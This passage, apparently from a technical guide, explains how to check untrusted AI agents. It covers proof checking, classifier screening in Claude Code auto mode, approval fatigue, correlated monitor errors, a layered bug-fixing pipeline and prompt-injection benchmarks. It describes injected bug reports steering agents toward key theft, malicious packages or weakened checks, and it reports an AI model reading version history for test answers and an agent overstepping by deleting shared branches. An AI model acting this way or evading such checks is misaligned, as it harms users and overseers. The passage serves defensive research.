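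The bound holds for every wrong product, even one a hostile model designed to pass, as long as the checker chooses r after the model commits to its answer. The model can therefore be untrusted in the strict sense. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds its numbers, the checker has to tolerate small differences, so a small error could get through.

Many problems have no known check of this kind. *Magic To Do* gives an example from finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Every finite field has elements whose powers include every nonzero element, but in 2016 nobody knew a generally efficient way to recognise such an element, let alone find one. Most of the work people give to agents is even harder to check this way, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary fair or a business plan sound.

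### Programs that arrive with a proof

If an answer has no cheap check of its own, whoever produces it can sometimes supply a proof that makes checking cheap. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, applied this to programs from untrusted sources. It works as follows:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The program's author supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
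3. Software on the owner's computer works out from the program itself a logical condition that guarantees the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this condition.
5. The computer runs the program, with no need to monitor it for breaches of that policy.

The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If someone alters the program in transit, the condition usually changes and the old proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program still obeys the policy.

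Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tested proof checking on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel and select network traffic. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs, which is easier now that AI models can write long formal proofs. The method suits an untrusted model because it doesn't matter how the model found the proof.

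Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, makes a similar division. Much of Lean is large and complicated, including the tools that help people search for proofs. Users don't have to trust those tools, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof against a short list of rules. A faulty search tool can waste time or produce a bad proof, which the kernel rejects. Programmers have also written separate checkers for Lean proofs, which can catch a bad proof that a bug in one checker might let through.

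In 2026, this arrangement had a demanding use in checking AI-written proofs. Cook (2026) recounts in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was a widely used assumption about how long a computer needs to solve a certain kind of logic problem. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a Lean-checked proof, so readers could know that the formal theorem was true without trusting the model or following its argument. Understanding the argument took longer, and Cook was writing about a simpler refutation that appeared a month later.

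### Checking that the proof is of the right statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one they wanted. Suppose a designer asks a model for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. The designer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

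Mistakes of this kind can be hard to spot in formal languages. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. So a statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic may mean something else, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it. A reader should check each definition the statement uses and have Lean list the axioms the proof depends on, since an extra axiom can assume the claim being proved.

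This is still far less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. An untrusted model can translate the user's request into a formal statement, but a person who understands both has to compare them and decide whether the translation is right. *No invoice leaves the company without the user's approval* is clear enough in conversation, but a formal version has to specify what counts as an invoice, which routes out of the company it covers, and whether approval of one invoice extends to a corrected copy.

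A proof also applies only to what its statement describes. Proving that a program never writes outside its own memory does not show that it keeps a secret, because the time it takes to answer might reveal the secret.

### Tests sample behaviour

When nobody can prove a program correct, the usual check is to run it on chosen inputs. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 would pass 3,000 random tests about 5 percent of the time. Passing all 3,000 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, at least for inputs like those in the tests. A company that runs the program a million times might still see several hundred failures.

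Freivalds' check needs only 20 rounds because a wrong product has at least a one-half chance of failing each round. A faulty program has no such minimum failure rate. It might go wrong on one input in a billion, and a dishonest author could choose which one, as with a backdoor. So if checking an answer takes little computation, it is better to check every answer while the program is in use than to rely on testing the program beforehand.

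Tests also lose their value if the model can see or change them. Anthropic has observed a Claude model looking through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The expected results should stay outside the model's sandbox, and someone other than the model should write or at least review the tests. The tested program is untrusted code, so it should also run in a sandbox, without permission to write the file that records whether it passed.

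### Screening, editing and referral

When an action has no formal requirement to satisfy, a weaker model can judge it. The designer may have grounds to trust the weaker model's intentions, but its judgement is less reliable than a calculation. There are three basic arrangements, which a designer can combine:

- **Screening.** The weaker model examines each piece of work and allows or blocks it. Whatever passes keeps the quality of the stronger model's work, but so does any harm that the weaker model overlooks.
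- **Editing.** The weaker model rewrites a doubtful part or does that step again itself. This can remove a problem that it only suspected, but the new part is no better than the weaker model can make it.
- **Referral.** The weaker model sends doubtful cases to a person. This works only while such cases are few enough for the person to study each one.

For example, a pipeline that produces software might accept changes with low suspicion scores, have the weaker model redo those in the middle, and send the few with the highest scores to an engineer. The thresholds should depend on how much harm a bad change could do and how many cases the engineer can read properly in a day.

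Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses screening and, as a last resort, referral. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the company's strongest model. An action passes through the system like this:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that only read or search files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
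2. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier gives a quick yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning, and makes the final decision.
4. If the action remains blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

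In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The classifier is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and deleting branches on the server affects everyone.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Removing the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and removing the results keeps out text from strangers. In Anthropic's tests, putting both back made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. The classifier missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.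 One drawback of the chosen inputs is that when an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

Work that one agent passes to another needs a separate check. The first agent's instruction looks like a user's message to the second agent, so everything in it appears authorised. The classifier therefore compares the task with the user's words before the handover, while those words are still available. It examines the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but can then only attach a warning.

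In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The problem is similar to choosing the right theorem, since the checker must infer what the user wanted from only a short, vague sentence.

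It is easier to give a checker facts than intentions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company improved the classifier mainly by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After the changes, the classifier missed 7 percent of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into real programming sessions, down from 12 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

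Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. This protection is limited because the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category. A network proxy that blocks every unapproved address doesn't depend on that judgement, so it should enforce the rule wherever the rule can be stated in terms of addresses.

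### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocks harmless actions and how often it misses bad ones. It used 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent was overeager, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data theft missed |
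|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The effect of these rates depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose the classifier examines 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. With both stages:

- harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40
- harmful actions allowed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

The classifier blocks about 48 actions altogether, and only about 8 of them are harmful. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases.

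| Stages | Harmful actions in 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed | Share of blocks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 10 | 849 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Both | 1 | 40 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Both | 10 | 40 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 17 | 68% |

The second stage prevents about 800 needless interruptions but lets roughly one more harmful action through. That trade is sensible for ordinary programming, where the agent can usually find another way and most mistakes are reversible, but it would be a poor one if a single harmful action could erase a company's records. The table also shows that if one action in 10,000 is harmful, about 49 of every 50 blocks would be false alarms, so a person reviewing every block would have good reason to expect each new one to be false.

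These results don't measure how the classifier would perform against a model trying to cause harm. The 17 percent figure comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far. It is also based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent. The artificial thefts are closer to hostile behaviour, but they are a fixed set that did not adapt to the classifier.

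A checker's miss rate can depend heavily on the cases used to test it. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment by other researchers, who placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other to make the boundary hard to judge. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81 percent. Some of those actions never reached the classifier because fixed rules had already allowed them. The account is secondhand and the test was designed to be difficult, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

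A very good result can be equally hard to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent, or less than one success in 720 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provided little evidence of whether the classifier helped.

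Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of approval, an agent with three attempts would succeed 43 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the system should stop after a few blocked attempts. If the designer doubts the agent's honesty, the system should also withhold its reasons for blocking, as SPA does, and refer the case to a person sooner.

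### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic built auto mode to counter approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to permission requests when they are frequent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts in earlier figures and 97 percent by August 2026.

People can approve almost every request without being fatigued. If 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.9 percent of them. Finding out whether people are paying attention requires measuring how they handle the dangerous requests.

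Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

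The fall from 17 to 5 percent is direct evidence of fatigue. But even 17 percent is poor, so most of the problem was there before the testers had time to tire. The testers were also working on someone else's project, and people might be more careful with their own files. The comparison comes from the company that sells the classifier, but the gap is too wide for modest flaws in the study to explain.

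Anthropic's data on real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Another model also graded the harm.

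People check work better when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because they noticed a danger, but they have evidently read it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the study, because an engineer reviewing one planned change is likely to pay more attention than someone who has already clicked through dozens of prompts.

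A designer who relies on human approval should measure how reliably reviewers catch dangerous requests. The system can occasionally show a reviewer a harmless imitation of one and record whether they catch it. If most reviewers don't, their approval should not count as protection in the threat model.

### Checkers that fail together

Adding a second checker helps less when it tends to miss the same harmful actions as the first. If two checkers each miss 17 percent of harmful actions, both will miss only 2.9 percent when their errors are independent, but 8.5 percent when the second misses half of what the first misses. In either case, false alarms nearly double if the two rarely block the same harmless action.

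Anthropic's study of testers allows a rough check on independence. The numbers below follow from the totals and two other figures Anthropic gives. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2 percent of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, not 6. The numbers are small, but commands that are hard for the classifier seem to be hard for people too. Adding these testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

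Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Some had hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the idea with 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Programmers at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, many times more often than independent errors would have produced, because separate programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. On two of those inputs, eight versions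 failed at once.

Developers train different language models on much of the same text, and the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same design, shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

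*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. When one model graded others' answers, it favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. These results concern exam questions and grading, not dangerous actions, so the exact figures don't carry over to a pipeline, but the results are a reason not to assume that any two models' mistakes are independent.

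Choosing a checker from another supplier still helps, particularly against tampering, but combining different kinds of checker is likely to help more. A type check or a proof checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Before relying on two checkers together, the designer should run both on the same harmful examples and count how many get past both, because this number can't be worked out from their separate miss rates. But if the specification is wrong, every checker that follows it will accept the same wrong result.

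### A theoretical limit and the state of its assumptions

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves two limits on filters, assuming certain cryptographic puzzles exist. For some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. There are also models whose harmful outputs can pass even a filter that runs for longer than the model. The researchers constructed these models for the proof, so the result rules out a filter that works for every model but doesn't show how often filters fail on the models people use.

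The proof needs puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut. Its main version uses RSA numbers, which are products of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes has a shortcut. That version is now in doubt. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which systems they meant, but *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

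Ball and colleagues also point to puzzles that rely on different mathematics, based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Evidence on these is mixed but mostly favourable. CIRG, a group that reviews threats to cryptography, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack requires far too many resources to threaten current standards. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has also led to slightly better attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. For lattices without that structure, Anthropic reported no better attack using quantum or ordinary computers, and CIRG considers the theoretical case for them stronger than before.

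The assumption that suitable puzzles exist therefore still looks sound, although it now depends more on lattices than on RSA. If it were false, designers would lose a proof that some filters must fail, but would gain no evidence that a particular filter works.

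## A worked design and how to test it

No check is certain to catch everything, so a pipeline needs several kinds of protection. In this example, the maintainers of an open-source project want an agent to read public bug reports and propose code changes. Anyone can file a report, and the finished code runs on users' computers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include a similar agent among their ten examples. The design below starts from the same threats and adds one protection at a time.

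The maintainers set three requirements:

1. No secret, such as an access key, leaves the pipeline.
2. No change skips the checks on its way to the main branch, the version of the code that users receive.
3. No harmful code reaches the main branch.

### A single agent with full access

The simplest version is one model that can change the repository, run shell commands and use the network. Suppose it reads a report that the program crashes when someone enters 29 February as a date. At the end, the stranger who filed the report has added that anyone who wants to reproduce the crash must first install a certain package. Such a report could lead the model to:

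- install a malicious package, which then runs with the agent's rights;
- write insecure code;
- send keys to an outsider, either in a web request or inside a change to the public code;
- alter the main branch directly or erase its history.

A faulty model could do much of this without a hostile report. It might also delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The trusted components are the model, everything it reads and every package it installs.

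Asking a developer to approve sensitive actions helps less than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent can add a line of code that needs a malicious package, then wait for the developer to install the package when the program fails to build. It can also write a dangerous web request into the program instead of sending the request itself.

### Adding a quarantined reader

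In the next version, a quarantined model reads one report and a read-only copy of the code. If it finds a bug, it returns a bug category from a fixed list, the file's number in the project's file list, and up to ten line numbers. Otherwise, it returns a value meaning "no bug found". Ordinary software checks this message and passes it to a second model, the writer, which never sees the report.

The reader has to search the code to find the right lines, so it needs one tool that Willison's quarantined model would not have. The tool should only search. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against offering the standard `find` command, which can also run programs on the files it finds.

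The content of the message largely determines how useful the agent remains. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower message that held only a file number and line numbers. Their undefended agent fixed 49.7 percent of 247 bugs, and the protected one fixed 14.6 percent, so it kept less than a third of its utility. The version described earlier, which added a bug category, kept about two thirds. It also used a newer model, so the extra field may not explain the whole difference.

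After this step, a hostile report can still determine where the writer works. It could make the reader point to the lines that check passwords and label them a bug, and an honest writer might then weaken the check. The writer may also find hostile text in the code itself, such as a comment from an earlier contributor. A faulty writer can still do everything the single agent could.

The writer, the code it reads and the software that checks messages are therefore trusted. The first two requirements no longer depend on the reader, but the third still does.

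### Moving the writer into a sandbox

The maintainers now treat the writer as untrusted, which lets them use the strongest model available. The writer works in a virtual machine with no network connection and no keys. The machine holds a fresh copy of the code without its version history, plus packages the maintainers approved and installed in advance.

Only a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, may leave the machine. A small program outside the machine extracts the patch without running any of it. The program rejects any patch that changes the tests, the build settings or the list of packages, or that is longer than 200 lines (an illustrative limit).

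The writer can no longer send out keys or change the main branch, but its patch can still contain anything. A web request hidden in the patch does nothing in the sealed machine but works normally once a developer or user runs the program. The trusted components are now the virtual machine, the program that extracts the patch and whoever decides to merge it.

With the writer confined, the maintainers could reconsider whether to let it read the original report. With the full report, it would probably fix more bugs, but more hostile patches would reach the later checks. As a compromise, the maintainers could give the writer only the typed message when its patch may merge automatically, and show it the full report only when a maintainer will review the patch.

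### Adding tests the writer cannot edit

A second sandbox, also without a network connection, runs the project's tests on the patched code. Software outside the sandbox supplies the tests and records the result.

The patched code must run in a separate process from the tests, because in a shared process a hostile patch could make the process report success and exit before any test had run. The testing software should start the patched program, send it inputs and compare the outputs itself.

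The existing tests usually passed before the patch too, so they cannot show that the bug is gone. The pipeline also needs a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A maintainer can write this test, or a quarantined model can draft it from the bug report. The model's test is weaker evidence, because the report may describe correct behaviour as a bug. For example, if a stranger reports that the program rejects a certain password, the model's test will pass once the program accepts that password, even if the program was right to reject it.

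A patch can still do harm in any situation the tests don't cover, for example by accepting every password on one particular date. The tests, the software that runs them and the second sandbox are now also trusted components.

### Adding a weaker reviewer

An older and weaker model from another supplier then reads the patch, the code around it and the typed description of the bug. It is instructed to look for changes unrelated to the bug, weakened checks and new uses of the network. It answers "accept", "unsure" or "reject".

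The reviewer doesn't receive the writer's explanation. Software also removes comments from the reviewer's copy of the patch, because the writer could use them to address the reviewer. Variable names and text strings remain and could still carry a message, so this precaution makes persuasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

The reviewer can stop a patch but cannot alter it or give it more authority. If the reviewer fails, the pipeline is no worse off than it would be without this step, as long as nobody has relaxed the other checks because of it. A subtle flaw that passes the tests can still get past the reviewer. The maintainers trust the reviewer to catch some of these flaws, and should record how many it catches when they test it.

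### Adding a gate that alone can merge

Finally, a policy gate receives the only credential that can change the main branch. It merges a patch automatically if all of the following hold:

- The patch's digest matches that of the patch that passed the tests and that the reviewer accepted.
- The main branch has not changed since the tests ran. Two patches can each work alone and fail together, so any change means that the tests must run again.
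- The patch leaves alone the files that handle logins, encryption and software updates.
- The pipeline has merged fewer than ten patches that day (an illustrative limit).

The gate rejects any patch that fails the tests or that the reviewer rejects. It sends the other exceptions to a maintainer, along with the report, the test results and the reviewer's answer.

A small flaw in an ordinary file can still reach users if it passes the tests and deceives the reviewer. A stranger can also submit thousands of reports to use up the budget. The maintainers now have to trust different components for different requirements.

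| Requirement | Trusted software and people | Trusted models |
|---|---|---|
| No secret leaves the pipeline | The sandboxes, the agent loops outside them and the gate | None |
| No change skips the checks | The same, plus the programs that extract patches and record results | None |
| No harmful code reaches the main branch | The same, plus the tests and the maintainers | The reader, the writer and the reviewer |

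The first two requirements no longer depend on how any model responds to a report. The third still does, because an attacker who controlled the writer could try to hide a flaw in a patch from every check. Maintainers who cannot accept this risk should have the gate send every patch to a person.

### What AgentDojo measures

Such a design can be tested on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many of the results above. It simulates four settings: an office suite with e-mail, a calendar and files; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. An agent works on 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or reserving a hotel, some of which take up to 18 tool calls.

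The attacker has 27 possible goals, such as sending money to a certain account. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every task with every goal. The office setting has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which gives 240 cases. The four settings together have 629. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

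The attack text appears where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an e-mail. The standard attack tells the model that it must complete another task before the user's. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated environment, for example whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

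AgentDojo produces three scores. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

These scores depend heavily on the wording of the attack. Against GPT-4o, the standard text succeeded in 47.7 percent of cases when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names. A version that called the model Claude succeeded in only 23.7 percent. Choosing the best of four texts for each case added about 10 percentage points.

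### What AgentDojo's scores leave out

Results on AgentDojo overstate how well defences that limit an agent's tools work. In one such defence, the agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. This cut attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5 percent. It works because the user's task often requires only reading, while the attack requires sending something. The tools for the task were enough to carry out the attack in only 17 percent of cases. In the bug-fixing pipeline, they are always enough to carry out the attack, because the task is to write code and the attacker wants the agent to write bad code.

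Stricter isolation, in which the planner never sees untrusted data, still would not stop an attack that only falsifies a result. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing that makes the agent always recommend that hotel. A bug report that sends the writer to the wrong lines is the same kind of attack. The original benchmark also gives an agent only one task per session, so it does not test whether an injected instruction could make the agent wait for a later task that brings the right tools.

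A single average hides how serious each attack is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured an average success rate of 57 percent across five attacker goals. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, one goal was to send a harmless e-mail, and another, which often succeeded, was to download and run a malicious script. CAISI had to add the script goal to the benchmark, along with goals for mass file theft and automated phishing.

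The newer AgentDyn benchmark matches a bug-fixing agent's work more closely than AgentDojo does. It includes GitHub tasks and, as *StepGuard* (2026) notes, third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow. Genuine bug reports are full of such instructions because they list the steps that reproduce the problem. A defence that makes an agent ignore every instruction in a report might do well on AgentDojo and still be useless for fixing bugs.

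### Why fixed attack lists overstate safety

A defence can score well on a fixed list of attacks simply because its designers have seen those attacks or similar ones. An attacker who has seen the defence can write a new attack against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

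Two of these defences change the prompt so that the model pays more attention to the user's request. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against them, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Competition participants also found 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against the other.

The two defences try to influence how the model uses its power but don't reduce that power. Their failure is therefore strong evidence against relying on the reviewer's instructions, which are the same kind of defence, but it is no evidence against a gate that withholds the credential.

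CAISI found a similar gap with a single model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others, where the best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what an agent is doing.

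More recent models resist fixed lists of attacks very well, which makes the gap easier to overlook. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for two of its models. The first row uses a fixed list of 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The other rows use a program made by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The program practised on 40 programming scenarios and then attacked the same 40.

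| Attack | Success per attempt, Claude Opus 5 | Success per attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Attacking program | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Stronger version of the program | 90.93% | 56.87% |
| Stronger version, with detectors that inspect tool results | 18.21% | 12.80% |

The two models swap order twice between the first row and the third, so the fixed list did not even predict which would hold up better. These results are for the models as customers receive them, with an older model answering whenever a safety filter reacts to a request. In the second row, that older model gave 95 percent of the answers counted as Fable 5.1's.

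Anthropic regards the stronger program as a stress test. Real attackers usually can't practise on their target, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Both points are weaker for the bug-fixing pipeline. An open-source project publishes its code and may publish its pipeline too, so an attacker could practise on a private copy for as long as necessary. The maintainers should assume an attacker closer to the third row than to the first.

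Updating a fixed list of attacks can change the measured success rate. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a 2.0 percent chance that an attacker would break Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, the list's makers had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure was 4.8 percent. Part of the increase may come from an older model that answered some requests in the second test.

### One attempt and a hundred

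A low success rate per attempt protects an agent only if attackers get few attempts. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on the first attempt. After 100 attempts, with the attacker able to learn from earlier failures, the success rate was 5 to 6 percent.

If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

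1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.001 and k = 100, this gives 9.5 percent. Persistence could therefore account for the whole rise to 5 or 6 percent without any increase in the attacker's skill. By July, Anthropic had stopped using this benchmark because its models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them.

The measured success rate also depends on whether attacks are counted per attempt or per scenario. In Anthropic's July test of Opus 5 on the 40 programming scenarios, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded. But the attacking program made 200 attempts at each scenario, and it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40. The low per-attempt rate would do little to reassure a company that runs one of those 13.

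CAISI saw the same effect when it repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. On a public bug tracker, an attacker can try again in the time it takes to file another report. The maintainers should measure attack success over as many reports as one person could file before anyone noticed, and limit how many the pipeline accepts from a new account.

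CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common. The maintainers of this pipeline should therefore take any attack that succeeds against the strong writer model and try it on the weaker reviewer model too.

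### What zero successes in 600 trials means

Suppose the maintainers try 600 attacks and none succeeds. As with the program tests described earlier, the true rate p may still be above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that gives a 5 percent chance of no success in 600 independent trials:

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005.

The maintainers can therefore rule out rates above about 0.5 percent, but not a rate of 0.4 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials quickly approximates this limit. Ruling out rates above 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 trials without a success.

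If each hostile report has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who files 100 of them has a 39 percent chance of at least one success. With 1,000 reports, the chance is more than 99 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent samples of the attacks the pipeline will face. Running 20 attack texts 30 times each produces 600 trials but tests only 20 texts. If none of the 20 ever works, the share of similar texts that would work could still be as high as 14 percent. Running more trials also doesn't measure the risk from a kind of attack that nobody tried. If all 600 reports were written to make the agent create a certain file, the result puts no bound on how often reports that point to the wrong line of code would succeed.

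Sampling is therefore most useful for the third requirement, which depends on how models behave. The maintainers learn more about the first two by inspecting the sandboxes and the gate, as they would with any other security software.

### Measuring what the protection costs

A pipeline that rejects every patch would pass every attack test, so the maintainers also need to measure how much useful work gets through. They can replay old bug reports whose correct fixes they know. The sample should include duplicates, feature requests and reports that make no sense. Jacob and colleagues removed feature requests from their benchmark, which was reasonable for their question, but a real bug tracker contains them.

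The following figures are illustrative. From 200 old reports, the writer produces 100 correct patches. The gate merges 65 of them, sends 25 to maintainers and refuses 10, so the rate of false refusals is 10 percent. The gate also sends 15 faulty patches to the maintainers, who then have 40 patches to review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take ten hours.

If each report costs $3 to process, the total is $600. Assuming the maintainers approve all 25 correct patches, the pipeline delivers 90 fixes at $6.67 each, plus almost seven minutes of a person's time per fix. In this example, halving the number of reviews would probably save more than switching to a cheaper model. It would also let the maintainers give each remaining patch more attention.

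The maintainers should measure delay by both the typical time from report to merge and the time for the slowest cases, because urgent bugs may be among the slowest. They should take all these measurements after adding each component to see, for example, whether the reviewer catches enough flaws to justify the correct patches it blocks.

Utility under attack is worth measuring separately, because a stranger who can't get bad code merged may settle for keeping a bug unfixed, and an overcautious pipeline makes that easy. Debenedetti and colleagues found that most models' utility fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. They also tested a detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool result looked suspicious, and it raised so many false alarms that utility fell sharply even without an attack.

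### Replacing each component with its worst output

Attack tests depend on someone finding a text that deceives a model. A more direct method is to assume that the deception has succeeded. The maintainers replace one component with a short program that returns the worst output the design permits, then run the rest of the pipeline as usual on a copy of the project. A harmless marker replaces the real damage. For instance, a patch might make the project's software print a certain word when it receives one unusual input.

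| Component replaced | Worst permitted output | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The lines that check passwords, labelled as a bug | The gate sends the patch to a maintainer |
| Writer | A patch that uses a symbolic link to change a test | The program that extracts patches refuses it |
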